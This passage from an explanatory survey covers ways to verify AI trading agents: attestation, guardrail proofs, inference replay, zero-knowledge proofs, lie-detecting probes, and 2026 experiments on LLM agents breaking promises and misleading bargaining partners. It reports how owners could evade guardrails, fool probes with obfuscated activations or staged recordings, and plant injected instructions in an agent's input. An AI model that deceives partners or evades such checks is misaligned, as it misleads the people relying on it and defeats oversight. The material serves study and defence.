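An old attestation might describe a program that the supplier has since replaced. The manufacturer can guard against this by sending a random number and requiring the hardware to include it in the signed document. That establishes what is running now, but the supplier can still install a different program later. The manufacturer can ask for a new attestation with every message, or it can share certain things only with the approved program. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute service gives a machine its working credentials only after checking its attestation. A manufacturer could release its confidential drawings on the same condition,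 so that a replacement program wouldn't get them.

An agent's abilities can also change while its code stays the same. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that picks up a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its program hasn't changed, so an attestation of the program doesn't reveal the new ability. Zhou proposes a certificate containing a hash of the agent's full list of tools, which a gatekeeper compares with the current list whenever the agent asks for access. Any new tool makes the certificate invalid until a person or organisation approves it.

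### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens what an agent receives, writes and does. An agent's owner can advertise a guardrail without running it, and a customer can't tell. The owner could prove that the guardrail was running by publishing the whole system, but that would reveal the instructions that make the agent worth paying for.

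The proposed solution puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program. The hardware measures this program, and the owner then loads the private agent into the wrapper as secret data. All the agent's messages and tool calls must pass through the wrapper. Customers can therefore check the guardrail without seeing the agent.

The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. OpenClaw ran in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. It could reach the model only through a local server inside the enclave, which applied the guardrail to everything passing through. The model itself ran outside the enclave, so customers also had to trust the company providing it.

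To test the system, Jin and colleagues acted as a dishonest owner. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the agent's answer 100 times, and the check detected every change. Hashes and signatures exist to catch crude tampering like this, so the result shows that the system works as designed, but not how it would fare against someone who found a flaw in the wrapper.

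Running inside the enclave increased response times by 34% on average. On one set of prompts, the agent's replies took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, 18.5 times as much as a typical one that can run OpenClaw without the enclave, mainly because the enclave has to keep the guardrail and everything it depends on in memory. That comes to roughly $140 a month, a small expense for a firm negotiating supply contracts.

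The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof that they had run. Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion weights that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, which combines these two error rates, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The other guardrail, Loki, picks out factual claims and looks them up on the web. It caught 81% of the false claims, and 29% of its alarms were wrong.

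For this reason, Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. The guardrail makes mistakes, and because its code is public, a malicious owner can search in private for harmful answers that it lets through. Their example is a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. A private agent that could run commands inside the enclave might also get around the guardrail, so they suggest limiting the owner's secret input to text instructions. They also want researchers to agree on which guardrails count as good practice, since few customers will read the code.

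Even a perfect guardrail of either kind would barely help the manufacturer. A content filter would pass the sentence "This batch meets the specification" whether or not it is true, because the text is harmless. Loki can't check the claim because the supplier's test records aren't on the web.

### Attesting the whole agent

The manufacturer would learn more if the attestation also covered the agent and its model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that does this. Omega runs the agents on an AMD processor and their language model on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, both of which protect their memory. The final report covers the platform, the model, any fine-tuning, the agent's code, the rules it runs under, the request and the result.

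Omega saves time by reusing its measurements of the parts that rarely change. Measuring the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. After that, each exchange adds about 0.2 seconds.

Omega also enforces rules on what an agent may do, using a separate program that the agent can't modify. In one example, an attacker plants text telling a shopping agent that guitars must be bought in pairs. A rule that permits only one purchase stops the second order, even though the model follows the planted text. A supplier could use such a rule to show that its agent can't send the manufacturer's drawings to anyone else. The manufacturer wouldn't need to know anything about the agent's disposition, because the rule holds whatever the model outputs.

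In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, agents on Omega took 7% longer per step than on ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of packaging software. These figures exclude the time spent on measurement. The prototype also ran without the design's secure start-up procedure and the hardware barrier between agents and the software that supervises them. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%.

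An automated prover confirmed that if a user's check succeeds, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the AMD and Nvidia hardware works correctly. Omega's design also assumes that each component behaves as its measurement implies, which is reasonable for a short conventional program whose code anyone can read. A language model's measurement identifies its weights, but nobody can tell from reading the weights how the model will behave.

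The hardware assumption has failed in practice. Researchers with physical access to a machine have forged attestations using equipment that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access, a position Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about a separate attack that also requires physical access, adds that the company plans no fix.

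Physical access to the machine matters more between trading partners than for most cloud customers. A customer who rents a protected machine mainly worries about intruders and curious staff at the cloud company. A supplier that runs its attested agent on its own premises has physical access and may have a motive to cheat. The manufacturer should therefore insist that the agent run in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the deal, and must then trust that company to keep the supplier away from the machine.

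Attestation also covers only the protected area. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's tools and external storage usually lie outside it, and that agents working together may run on different hardware, each with separate evidence to check. Several components seem ready for limited use, but they found no established system that combines them to protect a whole chain of agents.

### Running the model again

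A manufacturer that doesn't want to rely on chip makers can repeat the computation of the supplier's agent. If the agent says that a certain model wrote a reply, the manufacturer can run that model on the same input and compare the results.

The comparison is hard because the same model often gives different outputs on the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable next word, and produced 80 different answers.

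Their method allows for these small differences. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model scores every possible token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the supplier and the manufacturer start their random number generators from the same seed, they add identical noise. Suppose the manufacturer's copy gives "ordinary" a total of 12.40 and "standard" 12.39, and the supplier's agent wrote "standard". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the agent's word had a total of only 8, a different model or a person would be a more likely explanation. The manufacturer averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps between runs known to be honest.

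More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way of saving money. It was less reliable at detecting a slight increase in randomness when Qwen3-30B ran on two kinds of chip. Checking a text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the model can process the finished text all at once.

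*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a method that saves more computation by checking only parts of a reply. Llama 3 took 32 seconds to write 792 tokens, but a checker could regenerate the last 50 in 2.6 seconds, about 12 times faster. To catch tampering anywhere in the text, several checkers each pick a segment at random. If someone has altered 2 of 20 segments, one checker has a 10% chance of detecting it, and ten checkers together have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). If each of the ten checks two segments, the chance rises to over 88%. However, the regenerated text must match the original exactly, and the method failed when the checker used a different model of graphics chip.

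Spot checks can also cover a long relationship. Zhou derives a limit on how often an agent that has passed n random checks could still be departing from its declared model. An agent that departs from it in a share ε of its replies passes all n checks with probability (1 − ε)^n. A buyer who accepts a 5% risk of error can conclude that ε is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% after 100 checks and 0.3% after 1,000. But a deceiver may need to substitute only one reply, the one about the large order, and 0.3% of a year's correspondence could include it. The manufacturer should always check the most important replies and check the rest at random.

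In 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, Zhou also found that the most and least repeatable models differed by a factor of 5.8, so replay is weaker evidence for some models than for others. In a chain of agents, if one agent's work can't be repeated, every agent that builds on it also can't be verified.

The manufacturer can run these checks without trusting any hardware maker, but it needs its own copy of the weights and of everything the supplier's agent read, including its private instructions. Replay therefore suits agents that use open models and have no confidential inputs. A supplier with a proprietary model would have to give an auditor access to it.

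### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both requirements. The supplier, or the company that runs its model, publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and sends each reply with a proof that those weights produced the reply. The manufacturer can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip. It relies only on the mathematics and the software that implements it.

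Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues reported in November 2025 that an older system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of Llama-2-13B, not counting time spent on commitments. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, describes a much faster prototype, FlashProve. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives its speed as 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, or about 18 seconds for 2,000 tokens. This is only roughly comparable with the older zkLLM estimate, because that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) that each proof takes up about 19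 megabytes and that an ordinary processor with 24 threads can check it in about 17 seconds. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours on a smaller machine to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, and 17.7 hours to check them.

Other groups have made progress with smaller models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved that complete replies came from GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The start-up Attestable published figures for Gemma 4 31B in August 2026.

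| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 110 tokens a second | about 17 seconds |

The figures come from different hardware and text lengths, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Attestable's figures warrant more caution than the others because, as noze points out, the company called them alpha results, did not name its proof system, and had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the tests.

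*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the computation for Llama-2-7B. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

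Agents also rely on results from tools, so a proof about the model alone is not enough. The company running the agent could use the right model but feed it a false search result. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to the whole record of an agent's work, including evidence that each tool result came from the tool the agent called. For one run of a coding assistant, the proof took 100 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

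Proving a reply with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that appeared before FlashProve, described systems for proving replies as early-stage infrastructure. If a reply costs 1 cent to generate, a proof adds about 70 to 95 cents. That is too much to pay for every chatbot message, but a supplier negotiating a large contract could afford to prove the few replies that the manufacturer will rely on. For everything else, attestation is far cheaper, provided that the manufacturer accepts the hardware maker's word.

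### A known model with an unknown disposition

Even if the supplier proves beyond doubt that a certain network wrote its agent's replies, a reader can't tell from the network's billions of weights whether the agent will lie about a batch of parts. FairBot's behavior is easier to predict because its program is only a few lines long.

Knowing the model does help indirectly, because the manufacturer can look up that model's results on tests such as the MASK benchmark. Without attestation, a supplier could claim to use whichever model had the best score.

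But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Proof-of-Guardrail is designed to keep these secret, so the supplier could have told its agent to describe every batch as perfect. The manufacturer needs to see the instructions, or at least to have proof that the tests used the same ones. Even then, good scores show only how the model behaves in situations that testers thought of, and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues implies that an agent can earn good scores without being honest.

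### Reading lies from internal activity

A more direct approach is to look for signs of lying in the network while it runs. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Researchers record these numbers while the model is telling the truth and while it is lying, then calculate weights that separate the two cases. The resulting detector, called a linear probe, multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and flags a possible lie if the total is above a threshold.

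In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

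False alarms are one reason. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. A probe that catches 95% of lies and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag 95 lies and 99 true statements, so just over half of its alarms would be wrong. The false alarm rate could well be higher in negotiations, where a model has more reason to think about deception than in ordinary conversation.

Such a probe would still be excellent for deciding when a supplier forfeits its bond. In the earlier example, where a lie was worth 20 to the supplier, the bond had to exceed about 42. With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would only have to exceed 20 ÷ (0.95 − 0.01), or about 21.

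These numbers depend on the lies resembling those in the tests. Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues compared several lie detectors on *Liars' Bench*, a wider collection of lies by four open models. The detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. A false statement about confidential test records is a lie of this kind.

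An owner may also prepare the agent to pass the test. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) showed that attackers could get a model to comply with harmful requests while its internal activity looked harmless. The attacks often cut the share of these requests that a probe caught from 100% to zero. The probes looked for harmful content, but a lie detector that reads the same kind of activity may well have the same weakness. All these experiments used older models than those now in use, and detectors may do better or worse on newer ones.

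### Letting a trading partner run the test

The manufacturer can't run a probe on the supplier's agent because it sees only the agent's messages. The supplier could hand over the weights, but few owners of a proprietary model would agree to that.

A trusted execution environment offers a way around this. The supplier could load its model, and the manufacturer its probe, into a protected machine. A public program would run the two together and release only the agent's reply and the probe's score. The manufacturer would never see the model's weights, and the supplier would find it harder to train the agent to fool the probe because it would never see the probe. Omega already runs the model on protected hardware, so it has access to the internal activity the probe needs. Proof-of-Guardrail, as tested, does not, because its model runs elsewhere.

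Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same without special hardware. A proof of inference already covers the calculations that produce the model's internal activity, and a probe adds only one more weighted sum. But the supplier would have to know the probe to compute the proof, and could then train the model to evade it.

None of the prototypes described here includes a lie detector. A probe that detects lies in one model generally won't work on another, because each model represents text in its own way. To add a lie detector, the manufacturer would need examples of the supplier's model lying and telling the truth, with a record of its internal activity in each case. It could collect these inside the protected machine, if the supplier allowed enough trials. If the supplier's model is open, the manufacturer could build the probe on its own computers and use attestation to confirm that the supplier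 had not altered the weights.

Scores also leak information about the probe. A supplier that sees the scores for thousands of replies can work out roughly what the probe responds to, much as a forger learns from seeing which banknotes a shop rejects. The manufacturer could limit this by releasing the scores only to its own agent, or only after the deal.

### Staged evidence

In a negotiation, the supplier often provides the material that each of these checks examines. The simplest case comes from Proof-of-Guardrail's demonstration on the messaging service Telegram. A user asks the agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it and offers an attestation. In this version, the signed document covers the answer but not the question, so a dishonest owner could ask the agent about a government bond, get a signed reply that calls it a safe investment,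 and show that reply to someone who had asked about the token. Jin and colleagues' full design prevents this by including the question in the signed hash.

Fingerprints of a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. In some verification schemes, the provider sends a compressed record of this activity with each reply. Karvonen and colleagues offer a scheme that can detect a compressed model from just two tokens. But a provider can write any text by hand, run it through the correct model and record the activity. The fingerprint will match perfectly even though the model didn't choose the words. A provider could defeat a lie detector that examines recordings in the same way, by recording its agent reading out a true statement and attaching the recording to a false one. The detector therefore has to run while the agent answers, on the same computation that produces the reply.

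Even that doesn't help if the agent has been deceived, and a dishonest supplier may find it easier to deceive an agent than to train one to lie well. The supplier can run an honest agent, on a well-tested model with public instructions, and give it forged test certificates. The agent then reports in good faith that the parts meet the specification, so the probe finds no sign of a lie, and the attestation and proof of inference are valid too.

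The manufacturer might send its own agent to inspect the records, but if that agent runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier controls the files it opens and the network it uses. Attestation can confirm that the inspector's code is intact, but not that the database it reads is the one the factory uses. The manufacturer gets better evidence when it chooses some of the inputs itself. It can have a meter with its own signing key installed at the factory, or pick a part from the middle of a crate and send it to a laboratory that the supplier doesn't pay.

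## Experiments on whether language-model agents keep their promises

A manufacturer dealing with an unfamiliar agent will usually get only a promise, and rarely an attestation or a proof of inference. In theory, such a promise is worth little if the speaker gains by breaking it, but this assumes that the speaker cares only about its payoffs. Language models learn from text written by people, who often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. In 2026 several research groups used games to measure how well the models' actions match their words.

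### Promises the agents did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games for groups of three to five. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. With three players, a player gets back only half of each token they put in, so each does best by giving nothing, although all would do better if everyone gave everything.

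The prompt supplied the promise each model had "publicly announced", along with the other players' announcements and the goal of maximising the final payout. The model then chose what it would actually do. The other players existed only in the prompt, and each game lasted one round. On average, the models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%. Group size made almost no difference.

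Some broken promises hurt nobody, so Shi and colleagues sorted the lies by the effects they would have if the other players did what they had announced. The last column shows how often the models told each kind of lie when the game allowed it.

| Kind of lie | Agent's payoff | Group's result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
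| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

In one game, volunteers get 0, and everyone else gets 1 if at least one player volunteers or −5 if nobody does. Suppose an agent promises to volunteer and then doesn't. If someone else volunteers, the agent gets 1 instead of 0 and the group still has a volunteer, so the lie is win-win. If nobody else does, everyone gets −5 and the lie is sabotaging, although the agent may only have been betting that another player would volunteer. In the token game, every profitable lie is selfish, because each token an agent holds back lowers the others' payoffs. When diners split a bill, an agent can tell an altruistic lie by saying it will order an expensive dish and then ordering a cheap one, so that it enjoys its meal less but everyone pays less.

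The 56.6% can be compared with the rate for an agent that ignores its promises and always picks the best-paying action. The scenarios cover every promise the agent could have made, including foolish ones, so this agent would keep a promise only when it happened to match that action. It would break about half of its promises in the three games with two options and about five in six in the three games with six options, for an average of about 67%. GPT-5-mini broke 50% of its promises in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game, or 66.7% overall. A partner learns nothing from the promises of a model like this, because the model would have acted the same way whatever it had promised.

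Qwen3-30B, by contrast, kept all its promises in the token game. In a game about effort, it also kept most of the promises it could have broken for its own gain without harming the group. It may have been keeping its word or just repeating the number in its prompt.

The models rarely commented on breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 graded their explanations of 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale, from no mention of the promise to strategic reasoning about the lie, such as noting that nobody would see it. For most models, most explanations scored low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were usually maximising their payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have detected the conflict without mentioning it.

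Assigning the promises let the researchers put every model in identical situations, but an agent that breaks a promise it didn't choose hasn't tried to mislead anybody. An honest agent that was free to choose could have announced what it intended to do and then done it. The 56.6% therefore shows how weakly an assigned promise binds these models, not how often they would break promises they chose themselves. Shi and colleagues expected that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own as well.

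### Promises the agents made themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Agents Lie* (July 2026) by having five agents at a time play the six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced their intentions in turn and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. When all five agents ran the same model, the share of broken promises depended heavily on the game.

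| Model | A game with few broken promises | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (effort) | 96.7% (shared bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (effort) | 61.9% (volunteering) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (going to a bar that may be crowded) |

In a game where five diners split the bill equally, a cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and 6 to the bill, so the diner who switches gains 5 − 6/5 = 3.8 points and each of the others loses 1.2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, they each get 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, they each get 2. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their promises at nearly the same rate, but Llama's partners benefited from its lies. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive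 one, so they got 2 points. Llama agents, which broke 98.4% of their promises, announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99.

Repetition made some agents more truthful. Claude agents broke all their promises in the first round of the dinner game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. But truthful agents didn't necessarily cooperate. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, both models broke about 90% of their promises in the first round by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, but every agent kept earning 2 points a round. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 became less reliable, breaking 10% of its promises in the first round and more than 30% from the fifth round on.

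In the games with the most broken promises, the agents wrote more than 90% of their lies into their private plans beforehand. This looks more deliberate than the behaviour in the first study. However, the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

### Games in which talk helped

Free messages had better effects in the September 2026 experiments by Lorè and colleagues, where they made small models' play steadier and more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, one free sentence from each agent before each round raised cooperation from 58.6% to 82.1% of choices, and raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated from 42.2% to 72.3%.

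Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether the agents did what they said they would. Some of the steadying effect did not depend on promises. When the researchers replaced the partner's message to Qwen with unrelated statements such as "The sky is blue", those statements steadied Qwen's choices a little more than half as much as the real message had. For Falcon, the unrelated statements worked about as well as the real message.

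*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) compared what agents said with what they did. Pairs of Gemma 3 12B agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The software reversed one choice in ten at random, so an agent couldn't be sure whether its partner had meant to defect. Each agent had a hidden persona. Benevolent agents were instructed to care about their partner and not to want to deceive. Deceptive agents were instructed to care more about themselves and were allowed to consider misleading their partner. Neutral agents had no such instructions.

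After promising to cooperate, benevolent agents never broke their word, neutral agents broke it 1.1% of the time, and deceptive agents broke it 84% of the time. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured, in bits, how much a message revealed about the sender's next action. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about half a bit, and messages from deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits. Honest messages also helped partners recover from accidents. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without.

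The deceptive agents promised to cooperate too, so an agent's next action reveals much more about its persona than the promise does. Suppose a partner starts with a probability of 0.6 that the agent is neutral and 0.4 that it is deceptive, and both kinds make promises equally often. Leaving the random reversals aside, one kept promise raises the probability that the agent is neutral to

0.6 × 0.989 ÷ (0.6 × 0.989 + 0.4 × 0.16) ≈ 0.90

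One broken promise lowers it to about 0.02. These deceivers are easy to expose because they lie almost every time, whereas the patient enemy in Sobel's model would have kept its promises until it could gain more from a lie than from keeping its reputation.

### Why the results differ

In the first study by Shi and colleagues, the game ended after one round, so breaking a promise had no consequences. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their agents that there was a 70% chance of another round. Again leaving the reversals aside, an agent with these payoffs does better by cooperating with a partner that punishes defection if the chance of another round is above one half. The neutral agents may therefore have kept their promises out of self-interest.

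Repeating a game isn't enough by itself to make an agent honest, since GPT-5.2 kept breaking its promises over ten rounds of the dinner game. A diner can punish a cheat only by ordering the expensive dish, which also hurts the other diners, whereas a player in a two-player game can withdraw cooperation from the cheat alone.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found a similar contrast in a game where four agents share an orchard. Each agent either picks apples for itself or cleans up pollution so that apples keep growing for everybody. Without messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round, and the others earned 2.14 each. With messages, it earned 7.13 and they earned 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which it picked apples, it had promised to clean. The others kept cleaning because they couldn't stop it from benefiting.

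The timing of the messages matters too. The Gemma agents wrote each message after choosing their action, and the prompt reminded them of the choice, so to lie, an agent had to misdescribe a decision it had already made. In both studies by Shi and colleagues, the announcement came before the final choice, so an agent could break its word just by choosing a different action.

The most extreme results, 0% and 84%, come from agents given personas, and they largely show that Gemma follows instructions about whether to deceive. The neutral agents' 1.1% is better evidence of how the model behaves by default, but it comes from a single small model in a game that rewards cooperation.

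### How much listeners believe

An agent's false promise does harm only if its partner acts on it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer had a maximum. In one version, the seller knew both limits, while the buyer knew only its own limit and a range for the seller's.

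GPT-5.2 acted as judge and was given both limits and the whole conversation. It rated the seller's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest) and the buyer's credulity from 0 (ignoring everything the seller said) to 4 (complete trust). The last column shows the average share of the gap between the two limits that the buyer captured.

| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share |
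|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% |

An honesty score of 1 means the seller's claims were misleading but technically true. The buyers' scores fall between 2 (weighing claims critically) and 3 (tending to trust them). A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave different scores but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order.

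Although the sellers knew more and misled the buyers, the buyers got the better deals. Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that in about two thirds of trials, the side that didn't know its opponent's limit opened with an offer beyond that limit. The informed side knew that a deal was possible and conceded more. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's games and left only the prices, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, so the messages had on balance helped the buyer, despite the sellers' deception.

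Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, without rewarding it for deception. Trained sellers got higher prices, and their honesty scores fell by as much as 0.72 points. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers made a loss. A supplier that trains its agent only to make money may therefore make it less honest without intending to.

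Trusting agents lost more in the dinner game. Shi and colleagues found that Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's promises. Ten rounds of experience did not close the gap between Llama and the other agents.

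A listener that rejects most lies may still end up believing one. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, April 2026) simulated 150 travellers in New York, along with 100 agents that tried to steer them towards billboards. All the agents ran Qwen3-4B, and the travellers didn't know whom they could trust. The travellers rejected more than 90% of individual suggestions to visit a billboard, but even in the best of ten rounds of training, 70.7% of them reached one at some point. That figure counts every visit, so some travellers may have wandered there without being persuaded. But an agent that has a 90% chance of rejecting each lie, independently of the others, still has about a 72% chance of believing at least one of twelve.

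### When agents can see who kept their word

A record of past promises could help listeners decide whom to believe. In June 2026, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues tested this in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* with 20 GPT-5-mini agents. The agents built up industry and armies while using up a shared environment, and they all lost if it ran out. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours whom it would attack next, if anyone.

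When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of the agents' declarations proved false, compared with 65% when it permitted lying. In most false declarations, the agent made an empty threat or named one target and then attacked another. Only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. Agents must have broken a larger share of their peace promises, since many declarations were threats. However, every mismatch between declaration and action counts as a lie, even if the agent meant what it declared and changed its plans after the situation changed.

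In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall rate of false declarations barely changed, but agents broke promises of peace less often. The groups also preserved more of the environment: 54% instead of 40% when the prompt did not mention lying, and 61% instead of 46% when it allowed lying. The summaries may have helped agents judge their neighbours' declarations, and may also have discouraged the lies that would have hurt neighbours most.

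### Stated payoffs and hidden instructions

The researchers wrote the payoffs and instructions in all these experiments, and the results describe behaviour under those conditions. The same Gemma model kept almost all its promises when given one persona and broke most of them when given another. A manufacturer that knows the model but not its instructions can't tell which rate to expect. The models tested are also older than those now in use.

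The low rates of promise-breaking in repeated games don't show an honest disposition, since a patient deceiver would produce them too. The high rates are also ambiguous, because a model told to maximise its score in a game may treat announcements as moves, much as poker players don't consider bluffing dishonest.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of intent inside the model. They examined 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent promised to cooperate. The agent had chosen to cooperate in 25 of these rounds and to defect in the rest. A simple classifier using the text of the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance at telling these cases apart, while one using the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. The result is promising for detecting planned betrayal, but it rests on only 25 sincere promises by one model. It also concerns what the agent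 intended in a particular round, not what it would do under other instructions.

None of these games let a partner verify a promise before relying on it. The bargaining agents, for example, could not prove their price limits. Verification could change agents' behaviour considerably, as it did in the experiment by Mahmud and colleagues. An agent that breaks non-binding promises might keep one that a contract makes binding, or one that its partner can check by reading its program.

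## Experiments in which language models read each other's programs

A program is useful as a promise only if the other side can tell what it will do. Until recently, software was bad at working this out. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave a sample entry that runs its opponent against a particular program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. A deceptive program could beat this entry by cooperating only when it recognized that program's text and defecting otherwise.

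In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. A successor tournament in 2014 gave entrants a safe built-in way to simulate each other, so they no longer had to analyse code. Language models can now read programs written by strangers, and researchers have begun to measure how well the models do this and how they use what they learn.

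### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, built a reading test called SPARC from 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs come from a public library and average 76 lines. A model reads a program and predicts whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

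Names and comments can reveal a strategy, so the experiment used two disguised versions of the programs. The masked version removes comments and gives each strategy a meaningless name. The obfuscated version also replaces function and variable names with random strings.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
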